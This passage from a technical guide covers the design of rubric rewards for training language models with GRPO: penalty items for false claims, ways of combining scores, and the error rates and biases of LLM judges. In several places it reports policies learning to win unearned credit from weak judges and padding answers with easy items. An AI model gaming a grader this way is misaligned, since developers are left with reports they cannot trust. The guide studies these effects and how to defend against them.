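3. **Count the errors.** Suppose that among 64 answers about Challenger, 20 say that an engine exploded, six blame the heat shield and one blames lightning. All 64 say that the air was below freezing at launch, when it was 36 degrees Fahrenheit. The engine claim is the best target, as most groups of 16 will contain answers with and without it. About one group in five will have no heat-shield claim, which still leaves plenty of opportunities to penalize it. Lightning would be absent from nearly four groups in five, so a specific item may not be worth adding unless the error is dangerous. A penalty can't yet correct the temperature claim. The developer could first train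 the policy to imitate some correct answers, until a few rollouts get the temperature right.

4. **Write one affirmative item for each recurring error.** "States that a main engine exploded" is better than "Does not avoid blaming the engines", because judges have trouble with negated wording. The item should contain everything the judge needs and should not condemn nearby truths. For example, the temperature item must refer to the air, since the booster joint was colder.

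5. **Test the items on known answers.** The good answers should include one that rejects the engine theory and one that correctly describes the loss of Columbia. Neither should lose points. The bad answers should express each false claim in several ways, including inside an otherwise excellent answer. Reword any item that gets a wrong verdict. Then try false claims from a fresh sample of the policy's answers, to find out how many of its errors the items cover.

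6. **Refresh the items as training proceeds.** *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups in which every rollout received the same score. The cause was almost always that all the answers now met every item, and hardly ever that they all failed. A fixed rubric therefore loses its influence as the policy improves, while the policy may start making errors that the rubric doesn't mention. Repeat the sampling and checking at regular intervals, and add items for new errors without deleting the old ones. If the engine claim disappears, its item costs only one extra verdict per answer, and it will still be there if the claim comes back.

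## Setting the weights and adding up the marks

After writing items against false claims, an author has to decide how many points each one deducts and how to combine the points into one reward. For example, the Challenger key has five true statements worth 2 points each. If the author adds two false-statement items worth −4 each, "States that a main engine exploded" and "States that heat-shield damage caused the loss of Challenger", an answer can earn up to 10 points and lose up to 8. How much a false claim lowers the reward depends on both these weights and the formula that combines them.

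### Subtracting penalties or crediting their absence

HealthBench subtracts triggered penalties and, as Ravichandran and colleagues describe, divides by the positive points alone. Mahmoud and colleagues instead give an answer the points of every penalty it avoids, and divide by all the points, ignoring their signs. (The penalty half of the formula went unused in their own training.)

Let $E$ be the points an answer earns from true statements and $T$ the penalty points it triggers. Let $P$ be all the positive points in the key and $N$ all the penalty points, counted without their minus signs. The two scores are

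$$S = \frac{E - T}{P} \qquad\qquad V = \frac{E + (N - T)}{P + N}$$

With $P = 10$ and $N = 8$, the four Challenger answers score as follows:

| Answer | True statements | False claims | Original key | Subtraction ($S$) | Credit for avoidance ($V$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| C ("I don't know") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.22 |

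Crediting avoidance looks much kinder to "I don't know", which gets 0.44 for saying nothing false. Under GRPO this makes no difference. Since $E - T = P S$,

$$V = \frac{P S + N}{P + N} = \underbrace{\frac{P}{P+N}}_{\alpha}\,S + \underbrace{\frac{N}{P+N}}_{\beta}$$

$P$ and $N$ are the same for every answer to a prompt, so $V$ is just $S$ multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another. If the group's scores have mean $\bar S$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the rescaled scores have mean $\alpha \bar S + \beta$ and standard deviation $\alpha\sigma$. The advantage is then

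$$\frac{(\alpha S + \beta) - (\alpha \bar S + \beta)}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{S - \bar S}{\sigma}$$

Both rules therefore give A an advantage of +1.39, B +0.28, C −0.28 and D −1.39. Under the original key, B had +1.39 and A had +0.28, and D scored higher than C. The two penalty items reversed the order of A and B, and of C and D.

### What breaks the equivalence

The proof assumes that nothing alters the scores before they reach GRPO. HealthBench's rule breaks this assumption by raising negative scores to zero, and the training formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does the same. D then scores 0, like C, and both get an advantage of −0.82. Training then discourages "I don't know" as strongly as an answer that blames the engine and the heat shield.

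Once a response's total is below the floor, further false claims don't lower its reward, and correcting one may not raise it. If D dropped the engine claim, its total would rise from −4 points to 0, but its reward would stay at 0. If every rollout for a prompt totals zero or less, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Crediting avoidance never produces a negative score, so it needs no floor.

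Anyone copying HealthBench's rule should check whether the code applies the floor to each answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which uses HealthBench for testing, averages the signed scores over questions and mentions no floor for individual answers.

Adding another term to the reward also breaks the equivalence. The training runs in that paper subtract up to 0.5 from answers longer than 4,096 tokens. In the Challenger key, 0.5 is worth 5 points under subtraction and 9 points under credit for avoidance. Switching from subtraction to credit for avoidance would nearly double the length penalty relative to everything else, even if its nominal value stayed the same.

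Some training code subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A 4-point false claim then lowers the reward by 0.4 under subtraction and by 0.22 under credit for avoidance, and the ratio between the two varies by prompt. Crediting avoidance shrinks score differences most on prompts with the heaviest penalties, so those prompts count too little. Subtraction makes them count too much. For example, a rubric with 2 positive points and 8 penalty points gives scores from −4 to 1, and a single prompt like that can outweigh several ordinary ones. The same distortions affect an average score over a test set.

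A worse problem arises with the formula that Gunjal and colleagues use, which divides by the sum of the weights. This works when all the weights are positive, but with two −4 items in the Challenger key the sum is 2, and A would score 3. Adding a third −4 item, for lightning, would make the sum −2. A would then score −3 and D would score +2, so training would favour the half-false answer over all the others.

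### How easy items buy back a serious error

In any weighted sum, points gained on one item can offset points lost on another. An answer with all five true statements and the engine claim scores 10 − 4 = 6, the same as Answer A. Two extra facts, such as the time of the break-up and the name of the commission, cancel the penalty for a wrong account of the cause. A rubric with thirty items offers many more ways to offset such a penalty.

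*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, and argues that it pulls training toward items that are easy to meet. Each item is worth a fixed number of marks, however hard it is. Deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more marks than a reminder to drink fluids, although only the decision takes clinical reasoning. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favours, not a proof of what the training method will find.

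Compensation never makes a false claim worthwhile in itself, because the policy can earn the points for the commission without the engine claim, and deleting that claim would always gain 4 points. The harm comes from scoring whole answers. An answer that offsets its error with points earned elsewhere can still score above the group's average, and GRPO then reinforces every token in it, including the sentence about the engine. The penalty only shows up in comparison with similar answers that lack the claim, and a group of 16 may contain few of those.

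### Items that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to stop scoring items one at a time. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In emergency medicine these might be ruling out the worst possibilities, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns the combined weight of its items only if every one of them holds:

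$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, ignoring signs, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets positive item $i$ or avoids penalty $i$, and 0 otherwise. The full method also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. This clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains. The judge gives one verdict per group.

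The team trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with several scoring rules, three times each. The main outcome was again appropriateness, the score on the doctors' items:

| Scoring rule | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum plus one heavy item on appropriateness | 34.2 |
| Original items in groups | 34.9 |
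| Rewritten groups, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 |
| One overall mark from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 |

The paper uses its "adjusted weights" row as evidence that better weights would not have helped. The adjustment tripled the weight of items tagged as critical (13.5% of the total), set the weight of formatting and duplicate items to zero, and turned items about needless tests into penalties of −1. Those penalties made up only 2.6% of the items, and the rubrics had no others. The control shows that modestly reweighting a one-sided key has little effect, but it does not test a key with a third of its weight on penalties.

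The row below it suggests the opposite. The team added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight equalled the average weight of a group, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. With plain-sum scoring, the added item raised appropriateness almost as much as grouping did. Part of that gain comes from overlap, because the item covers nearly the same things as the doctors' items. Still, a heavily weighted item aimed at the missing quality can work in a plain sum.

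No rule in the table brought the score back to the untrained model's level. The same was true of an eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 with rewritten groups. A high mark in one group can still make up for a low mark in another. Answers under the full method were also about 9,800 characters long, compared with 3,000 before training.

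Grouping also doesn't penalize a false claim that no item mentions, so Answer B still gets full marks on the original Challenger key. In the paper's experiments on edited answers, the needless high-risk test didn't lower the score under the weighted sum. It lowered the score by 1.4 points out of 100 when the original items were grouped, and by 5.8 once the groups had failure clauses. Most of the deterrent therefore came from the failure clauses, which put the fault into the text that the judge reads.

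The scores also depend on which group the penalties are in. Suppose the author puts both Challenger penalties in a group with the O-ring and the cold morning, worth 12 points, and the other three facts in a group worth 6. Answer B drops to 0.33. But C and D both get 0, because an answer of "I don't know" doesn't name the O-ring.

The average value of an item in a group also depends on how often the answer satisfies the rest of the group. If the policy mentions the O-ring in 80% of its answers and the cold in 10%, and avoids the heat-shield claim in 90%, then avoiding the engine claim is worth an average of 12 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.9 points (assuming the items are independent), compared with 4 in a plain sum. Putting the two penalties in their own group raises the value of avoiding the engine claim to 7.2 points and gives "I don't know" a score of 0.44, well above D's 0. Penalties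 therefore belong in a separate group, or with facts that the policy nearly always gets right.

### Letting one false claim cancel everything

Under a veto, credit on other items cannot make up for an error. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Their rubrics have about seven items per question, including pitfalls that describe common hallucinations and reasoning mistakes. If the judge confirms a pitfall, the answer loses its credit for the final result and for every positive item. Each pitfall has a weight of −1 or −2, but the size makes no difference under a veto.

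A veto leaves Challenger answer A with 0.6 and gives B, C and D zero. That is severe on B, but it has the same problem as the floor. A policy that can't answer the question gets the same score for admitting it as for inventing two causes, and once it has made one false claim, more of them don't lower its score.

The results of Tian and colleagues don't show whether the veto helped, because no version in their comparison used the rubric without the veto. On their general and knowledge benchmarks, a policy rewarded only for the final answer averaged 66.25. Adding the rubric to the reward as a single score raised this to 67.74. Crediting each item separately, and only up to the sentence that the judge cited for it, raised it to 68.04. The comparison also measures accuracy on benchmarks, not the number of hallucinations, and rests on one training run per version. The answer-only run used larger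 batches, so even the gain from adding rubrics could have another cause.

A veto also makes the judge's mistakes expensive. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with a panel of stronger models, 4.8% of the medical verdicts from their better training judge were a mistaken "yes". For the cheaper one the figure was 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science. Those are shares of all verdicts on ordinary items, so they are only a rough guide to penalties. If a judge wrongly flags each pitfall at a fixed rate, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer with no false claims loses everything is:

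| Rate of wrong flags per pitfall | 1 pitfall | 2 pitfalls | 5 pitfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% |

One wrong flag on a perfect Challenger answer lowers its score by 0.4 under subtraction and by 1.0 under a veto. The veto lowers the scores of the best answers most because they have the most credit to lose. Random mistakes by the judge mainly slow training, but a mistake it makes consistently is more dangerous. If the judge flags every answer that mentions the engine theory in order to reject it, the policy will learn to leave the misconception uncorrected.

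Tian and colleagues do not count a failed call to the judge as a violation, which guards against technical faults but not wrong verdicts. Asking the same judge again may not help much. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, repeated verdicts from GPT-5.5 on the same answer and item differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time, so a judge that is wrong once will probably be wrong again. Checking the verdict with a different model is a better safeguard.

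### Weighting items by what they reveal

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum altogether. It treats each answer like a student whose ability an examiner infers from the pattern of right and wrong responses. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ passes item $j$ is

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which half of answers pass, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the item separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the item, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a starting assumption that most answers are near average.

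Under this rule, a surprising verdict counts for more. If answers of a given quality pass an item 90% of the time, failing it moves the estimate nine times as much as passing it. This works well for false claims that few answers make, because making one becomes strong evidence against the answer.

The method includes pitfalls by coding "avoided" as a pass and pooling them with the positive items. It then assumes that every verdict reflects a single underlying quality, and that better answers are more likely to pass every item. Training on one-sided keys gives reason to doubt this. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy met many more presence-based items after training and slightly fewer absence-based ones. If the fullest answers also make the most false claims, answers that avoid a pitfall will tend to score lower on the positive items.

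The model can't represent such an item, because it requires $a_j$ to be positive. The closest fit would be a value near zero, and the pitfall would then hardly affect the reward. A larger penalty wouldn't fix this, because the rubric's points don't enter the reward. In a simpler version of the model, with a logistic curve and the same discrimination for every item, only the number of passes affects the ranking. Answers A and B each pass five of the seven Challenger items, so they would tie whether the penalties were worth 4 points or 40.

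The model also treats the verdicts on different items as independent among answers of the same quality. Items that contradict a rewarded fact violate this assumption, because an answer that calls the morning cold will almost never call it warm. The model therefore counts one piece of knowledge twice. The paper's own check found that answer quality explained 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of items, and that the remaining dependence was concentrated in items with similar wording.

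Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more rubric items when trained with the method than with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. Two other models did about equally well with either method (differences of −0.2 and +0.1 points). Each figure comes from one training run, and none measures false claims separately. When the team froze the network that predicts difficulty and discrimination, the gain was 2.4 points in medicine but only 0.1 on the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, which, unlike the others, contain pitfalls. Those rubrics also differ in other ways, so this is at most weak evidence that the pitfalls explain the smaller gain.

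The method can also save money by judging only the most informative items. Judging half the items kept the average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every item judged. But an item that 99% of answers pass gives only about a ninth as much information as one that half of them pass. A penalty item that the policy has learned to avoid triggering would therefore often go unjudged, so anyone using this selection should exempt penalty items.

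### Choosing a rule and a penalty size

For most rubrics, a weighted sum with no floor is the best place to start. It preserves the author's weights, each additional listed error still lowers the score, and one wrong verdict has a limited effect. If the software requires rewards between 0 and 1, giving points for avoiding listed errors produces the same GRPO advantages as subtracting points for making them. In that case, any length penalty should be set in rubric points so that it keeps its size relative to the items.

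A practical way to size a penalty is to write a few plausible answers, rank them as a reader would want, and find the smallest penalty that reproduces the ranking. In the Challenger key:

- For A to beat B, and for "I don't know" to beat D, each false claim must cost more than 2 points.
- For A to beat a complete answer that also blames the engine, that claim must cost more than 4.
- For "I don't know" to beat the same complete answer, it must cost more than 10.

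The −4 in this example therefore leaves a tie that the author may not want. It also sets how sure the policy should be before it makes a listed claim. With +2 for a true claim and −4 for a false one, making the claim raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 67%. Penalties can also vary by error, so a wrong cause might deserve −10 and a wrong break-up time −1.

Very large penalties bring little extra deterrence under GRPO. Suppose that among 16 rollouts, eight score 0.8, seven score 0.6, and one would score 0.8 but says that an engine exploded:

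| Penalty in points | Advantage of the answer with the false claim | Gap in advantage between clean answers at 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.88 | 2.02 |
| 4 | −2.36 | 1.64 |
| 10 | −3.54 | 0.83 |
| 20 | −3.79 | 0.42 |

One rollout in 16 cannot go below −3.87, however large the penalty. Raising the penalty from 4 points to 20 discourages the false claim somewhat more, but it removes three-quarters of the signal that separates the better clean answers from the weaker ones.

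A penalty equal to the sum of all the positive points serves most of the purpose of a veto. An answer that makes the penalized claim can't outscore a blank one, but its score still rises if it drops a second false claim or adds a true statement. A veto makes sense only for an error that makes the whole answer dangerous, and only after the judge has marked a large set of answers without that error and wrongly flagged almost none. Grouping suits questions where a partial answer, such as a treatment plan that omits the emergency referral, is of little use.

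None of these experiments varied the size of a penalty for false claims while keeping everything else fixed. A closer test, with heavier weights on absence-based items, appears in the discussion of claims that no item anticipated. Until there is better evidence, developers should treat the first weights as a guess. They should also separately record the points earned and the penalties triggered during training, because the total can keep rising while the policy makes more false claims, as long as it adds true statements faster.

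## Getting the judge to mark penalty items correctly

A penalty only works if the judge marks "yes" when the fault is in the answer and "no" when it isn't. Two biases interfere with this. Yes-bias is a tendency to mark "yes" regardless of the item, much like acquiescence in survey respondents. Credulity is a tendency to accept any claim in the answer. A balanced key offsets yes-bias but doesn't correct for credulity.

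### Why balance offsets only one bias

Suppose a judge wrongly answers "yes" to 20% of the items that an answer doesn't meet, and makes no other mistakes. Answer C in the Challenger example, "I don't know", meets no items. On the original key, with five true statements worth 2 points each, it gets an average of 2 points out of 10, a score of 0.2. If the key also has two false-statement items worth −4 each, the same bias subtracts an average of 1.6 points, lowering C's score to 0.04.

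More generally, let $f$ be the rate of wrong "yes" verdicts, $S$ the score that a perfect judge would give, and $P$ and $N$ the positive and penalty points in the key. The average score is then

$$(1-f)\,S + f\,\frac{P-N}{P}$$

The second term is the unearned credit, and it disappears when $N$ equals $P$.

If $f$ is the same for every rollout, GRPO cancels this credit anyway. Balance matters more when the judge gives some answers more wrong "yes" verdicts than others, as it probably does for long answers full of relevant words. Suppose two answers contain nothing on the key, and the judge wrongly answers "yes" to 30% of the items for the longer one and 10% for the shorter one. The longer answer scores 0.2 higher on the original key and 0.04 higher on the key with penalties.

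Penalty items offset a judge's bias toward answering "yes" only if they are worded so that "yes" subtracts points. An item that awards points for "The response avoids misinformation" can add to the unearned credit such a judge gives.

If a single item worth −8, "Contains a factual error", replaced the two penalties, Answer B should score 0.2, since it contains all five true statements and both false claims. But a credulous judge that treats it as true that an engine exploded and that heat-shield damage caused the loss would find no error and give B full marks, however large the penalty. Items that name the false statement are less vulnerable, because the judge can mark them correctly without identifying the statement as false.

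### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models, using answers from an untrained seven-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

| Judge | Medicine: wrong "yes" | Medicine: wrong "no" | Science: wrong "yes" | Science: wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
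| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five judges gave unearned credit more often than they withheld earned credit, and the weaker judges mostly did so by a wider margin. But this doesn't prove each one leans toward "yes", because a judge has more chances to give a wrong "yes" when most items are unmet. On the team's medical test prompts, the untrained model met roughly 30% of the items. At that rate, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly accepted about 15% of the unmet items and wrongly rejected about 23% of the met ones. Its lean toward "yes" is clearer in science, where it would disappear only if the answers met fewer than about 18% of the items.

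These rubrics had no penalty items, so the table doesn't show how well the judges would mark such items. The frontier models are also an imperfect standard. On a separate set of positive items marked by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the frontier models did.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested a judge on short science answers built from known parts, so the correct marks were known and the two kinds of error could be counted separately. Each answer contained some of the ten statements on a checklist. Most of the missing statements were replaced by a near miss, a sentence of similar length that made a different claim about the same subtopic. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. This is a strong lean toward "yes", but it comes from a single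 model and answers designed to be confusing.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that judges accept false claims too readily. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback, which included wrong suggestions and references to code that the student had not written.

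Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, but one that called everything valid would be right 92.5%of the time.

A judge that misses most errors weakens the penalty. Let $H$ be the share of faulty answers that the judge penalizes and $F$ the share of clean answers that it penalizes by mistake. On average, a penalty of $c$ points then separates faulty answers from clean ones by only

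$$c\,(H - F)$$

With $H = 0.25$ and $F = 0.04$, a 4-point penalty has the effect of a 0.84-point one. If a true claim earns 2 points, making a claim raises the expected score whenever it is more than 30% likely to be true. With a perfect judge, that threshold would be 67%. A 19-point penalty would restore the intended average effect of 4 points, but every clean answer that the judge wrongly flagged would lose 19 points.

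Jain and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier, and checking feedback on code takes more reasoning than looking for a named claim. Current judges may do better, but a developer should measure $H$ before relying on a general item such as "Contains a factual error".

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues also collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three frontier models refused it. A language model described the cause of each mistake, and another sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here apply them to Challenger:

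| Type of mistake | Share | Item | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Names both the O-ring and the cold" | only the cold |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "States that engineers had objected to launching" | a remark that the decision to launch was flawed |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "States that the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch" | a remark that it broke up soon after launch |

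GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. On a penalty item, the same loose marking would penalize good answers. For example, an answer that describes the burn damage to the engines might trigger "States that a main engine exploded". Short items with a single condition make the first type of mistake less likely, and exact wording does the same for the third.

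Training makes the problem worse when the judge is weak, because the policy learns which answers get unearned credit. Every 25 steps, the team checked which items the policy had newly received credit for. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

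*MetaRubric* reports a direct test of whether credit depends on what the answer contains. The team took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular item during training. GPT-5.5 then removed everything that could satisfy the item but kept the generic remarks. As a control, it made another copy of each answer in which it removed generic remarks and kept the required content. The table gives the share of awards that survived each edit:

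| Judge | Required content removed | Generic remarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 points more than removing filler did. Some of the original awards were probably wrong, so the test doesn't measure an ordinary error rate, but it does show that most of the credit in this sample didn't depend on the content it was supposed to reward.

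Under the proposed remedy, the judge gives each item separate scores for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The item's final score is the lowest of the three. For example, an answer that gives a wrong sample size contains the required information but doesn't satisfy an item that asks for the correct number. Policies trained with the full method were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, than policies trained with GRPO and an ordinary judge. The method also changes the prompts, the weights and the wording of the items, so the three scores may account for only part of this gain.

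*Rubric Dropout* tracks over-crediting during training with what it calls the overclaim fraction, the share of items that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger one, the fraction late in medical training averaged 40.4% for a policy with 8 billion parameters and 57.6% for one with 1.7 billion.

At each training step, the method leaves out a random selection of items, the same for every rollout of a prompt, so that the policy can't rely on the same easy credit every time. Leaving out about half the items reduced the larger policy's overclaim fraction from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, so most of the over-crediting remained. Anyone who combines this method with penalties should exempt the penalties from removal. Otherwise, a step that leaves out three of the seven items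 in the balanced Challenger key at random has a one-in-seven chance of removing both penalties and making the key one-sided again.

### Evidence of a bias toward "no"

Outside rubric grading, several studies have found the opposite tendency. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, including purely linguistic ones such as whether a sentence is a definition. In English, turning a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

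A general tendency to disagree could explain that result, so Braun also asked the models whether they *disagreed* with a statement. Four of the five again answered "no" more often, even though "no" now meant agreement, so the bias seemed to be toward the word itself. Questions in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used reversed questions to separate real caution from a preference for a word. They asked models whether using a tool in a given situation was wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room, and then whether it was a mistake. A cautious model endorses the tool less often under both wordings, while a model that favours "no" looks cautious under the first and permissive under the second. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four strongly preferred "no", and the other twelve remained cautious without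 that strong preference.

These tasks differ from rubric grading in ways that could reverse the bias. The models judged a legal text or a practical situation and gave a one-word answer, whereas a rubric judge searches a long answer for particular content and usually must explain its verdict. The policy has also learned to write answers that win credit, and a long answer contains many near matches that could justify a "yes". The studies also used different models, so the task may not fully explain the difference in bias.

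A developer therefore can't assume which way a particular judge is biased. A judge biased toward "no" would miss false claims as well as withhold credit for true ones, and adding more penalty items would not correct the bias.

A judge's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models review code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of earlier verdicts. When most of the earlier verdicts were the same, the next one shifted toward them by about five percentage points on average. Mostly-"no" histories had about 1.5 times the effect of mostly-"yes" ones, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item or, failing that, mixing items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no".

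Rubric judges often mark a whole list of items in one call. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a halo effect in this set-up, where judges tend to score separate criteria alike. The effect may often be small. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges mark medical items one at a time instead of all together, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Marking only the penalty items separately would still be an easy precaution.

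### Negated items and reversed meanings

The wording of an item can also turn a correct reading of the answer into a wrong verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in several forms, including an affirmative one and a negated one with the same meaning. Six inexpensive models applied them in Korean and English. The table gives the agreement between models from different companies on short test conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

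| Language of the item | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| English | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Across all the conversations, a model's verdicts on the affirmative and negated versions contradicted each other in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. In one case, the Korean item required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, but returned the verdict "violated". Someone who read only the judge's account of the evidence would not have noticed the mistake.

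Claude models wrote all the test material and no human labelled it, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. But when a judge gives different verdicts on two items with the same meaning, at least one verdict must be wrong. Asking the judge for an explanation before the verdict improved agreement in both languages, though agreement was still lower on Korean items.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) instead reversed what an item asked for and kept the answer the same. The judge should have changed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A separate test kept the item the same and replaced an answer written to violate it with one written to satisfy it. The judge changed its verdict in 37.7% of those cases.

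The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that few developers would now choose. Another small model wrote the reversed items, and some may not have been exact opposites, so an unchanged "no" could sometimes be correct. Even so, the rates are too low to justify using this judge for penalties without further testing.

A judge may misread a penalty item by taking "met" to mean that the answer is good. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores legal answers with items worth between −10 and 10 points, and a negative item's points count when the answer shows the fault it describes. The judge prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used includes this rule, with the example that a concise answer does not meet the item "Is overly verbose". The HealthBench grading prompt reproduced in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does too.

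If a judge reverses its verdict on a penalty item in a share $r$ of cases, then $H = 1 - r$ and $F = r$, and the penalty keeps $1 - 2r$ of its strength. At $r = 10\%$, a 4-point penalty works like a 3.2-point one. At 50% it has no effect, and above that the policy gets more reward by making the false claim.

The simplest protection is to have the judge answer only a factual question, such as "Does the response state that a main engine exploded?", and have the training code apply the minus sign. An affirmative question like this also avoids the negation problem.

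### Why a second judge is a weak check

The choice of judge matters more when the judge is related to the policy. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges can favour their own answers even on items that a program can check. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. Negative items were more prone to this favouritism than positive ones, though some topics, such as communication, had a larger effect. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the standard for correct marking on HealthBench was a majority vote of five models. Using a judge from a different model family is still a sensible precaution.

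Judges from different model families can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges from three companies with two "decision models", which return probabilities and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. Most of the tests used rating scales instead of yes-or-no items, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between judges as proof.

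Voting rules have the same limit. When Jain and colleagues used a majority vote of 14 judges, it caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Marking feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges rejected it raised this to only 30.9%.

Using human labels to estimate each judge's error rates, and then correcting the share of feedback that the judges had called valid, reduced the largest error in the estimated share from 2.8 percentage points with the four-vote rule to 1.2. This correction helps a developer who wants to know how often a model is right. It can't repair a reward during training, because it adjusts an average without identifying which answers the judge got wrong.

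### Testing the judge before and during training

The following checks need a few hundred answers whose correct verdicts people have established.

1. **Give the judge paired items of opposite polarity.** For each answer, ask in separate calls whether it states that a main engine exploded and whether it is free of that claim. Exactly one is true, so the two "yes" rates should add up to 100%. If they are 40% and 72%, the total is 12 points too high, which suggests an average lean of 6 points toward "yes". A total below 100% suggests a lean toward "no". Inspect the contradictory pairs by hand, because some will come from misreading the item.

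2. **Plant errors.** Paired items can't detect credulity, since a judge that accepts a false claim can consistently report that the answer contains an error ("no") and that it is free of errors ("yes"). Insert known false claims into good answers, as when testing the items, and count how often the judge applies the penalty.

3. **Take the errors out again.** The penalty should disappear with the false claim, and it should not apply to clean answers that come close to the fault. For positive items, remove the required content, as in the *MetaRubric* test, and check that the credit disappears too.

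4. **Report four error rates.** Positive items and penalty items each need a rate of wrong "yes" verdicts among unmet items and a rate of wrong "no" verdicts among met ones. A single accuracy figure would mostly describe the positive items, which are usually far more numerous.

5. **Look at individual items.** In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes. Rewriting a few items may therefore help more than replacing the judge.

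Even if a judge wrongly flags none of 100 clean answers, its true rate of wrong flags could be as high as about 3%. That rate may be acceptable for a 4-point penalty but not for a veto.

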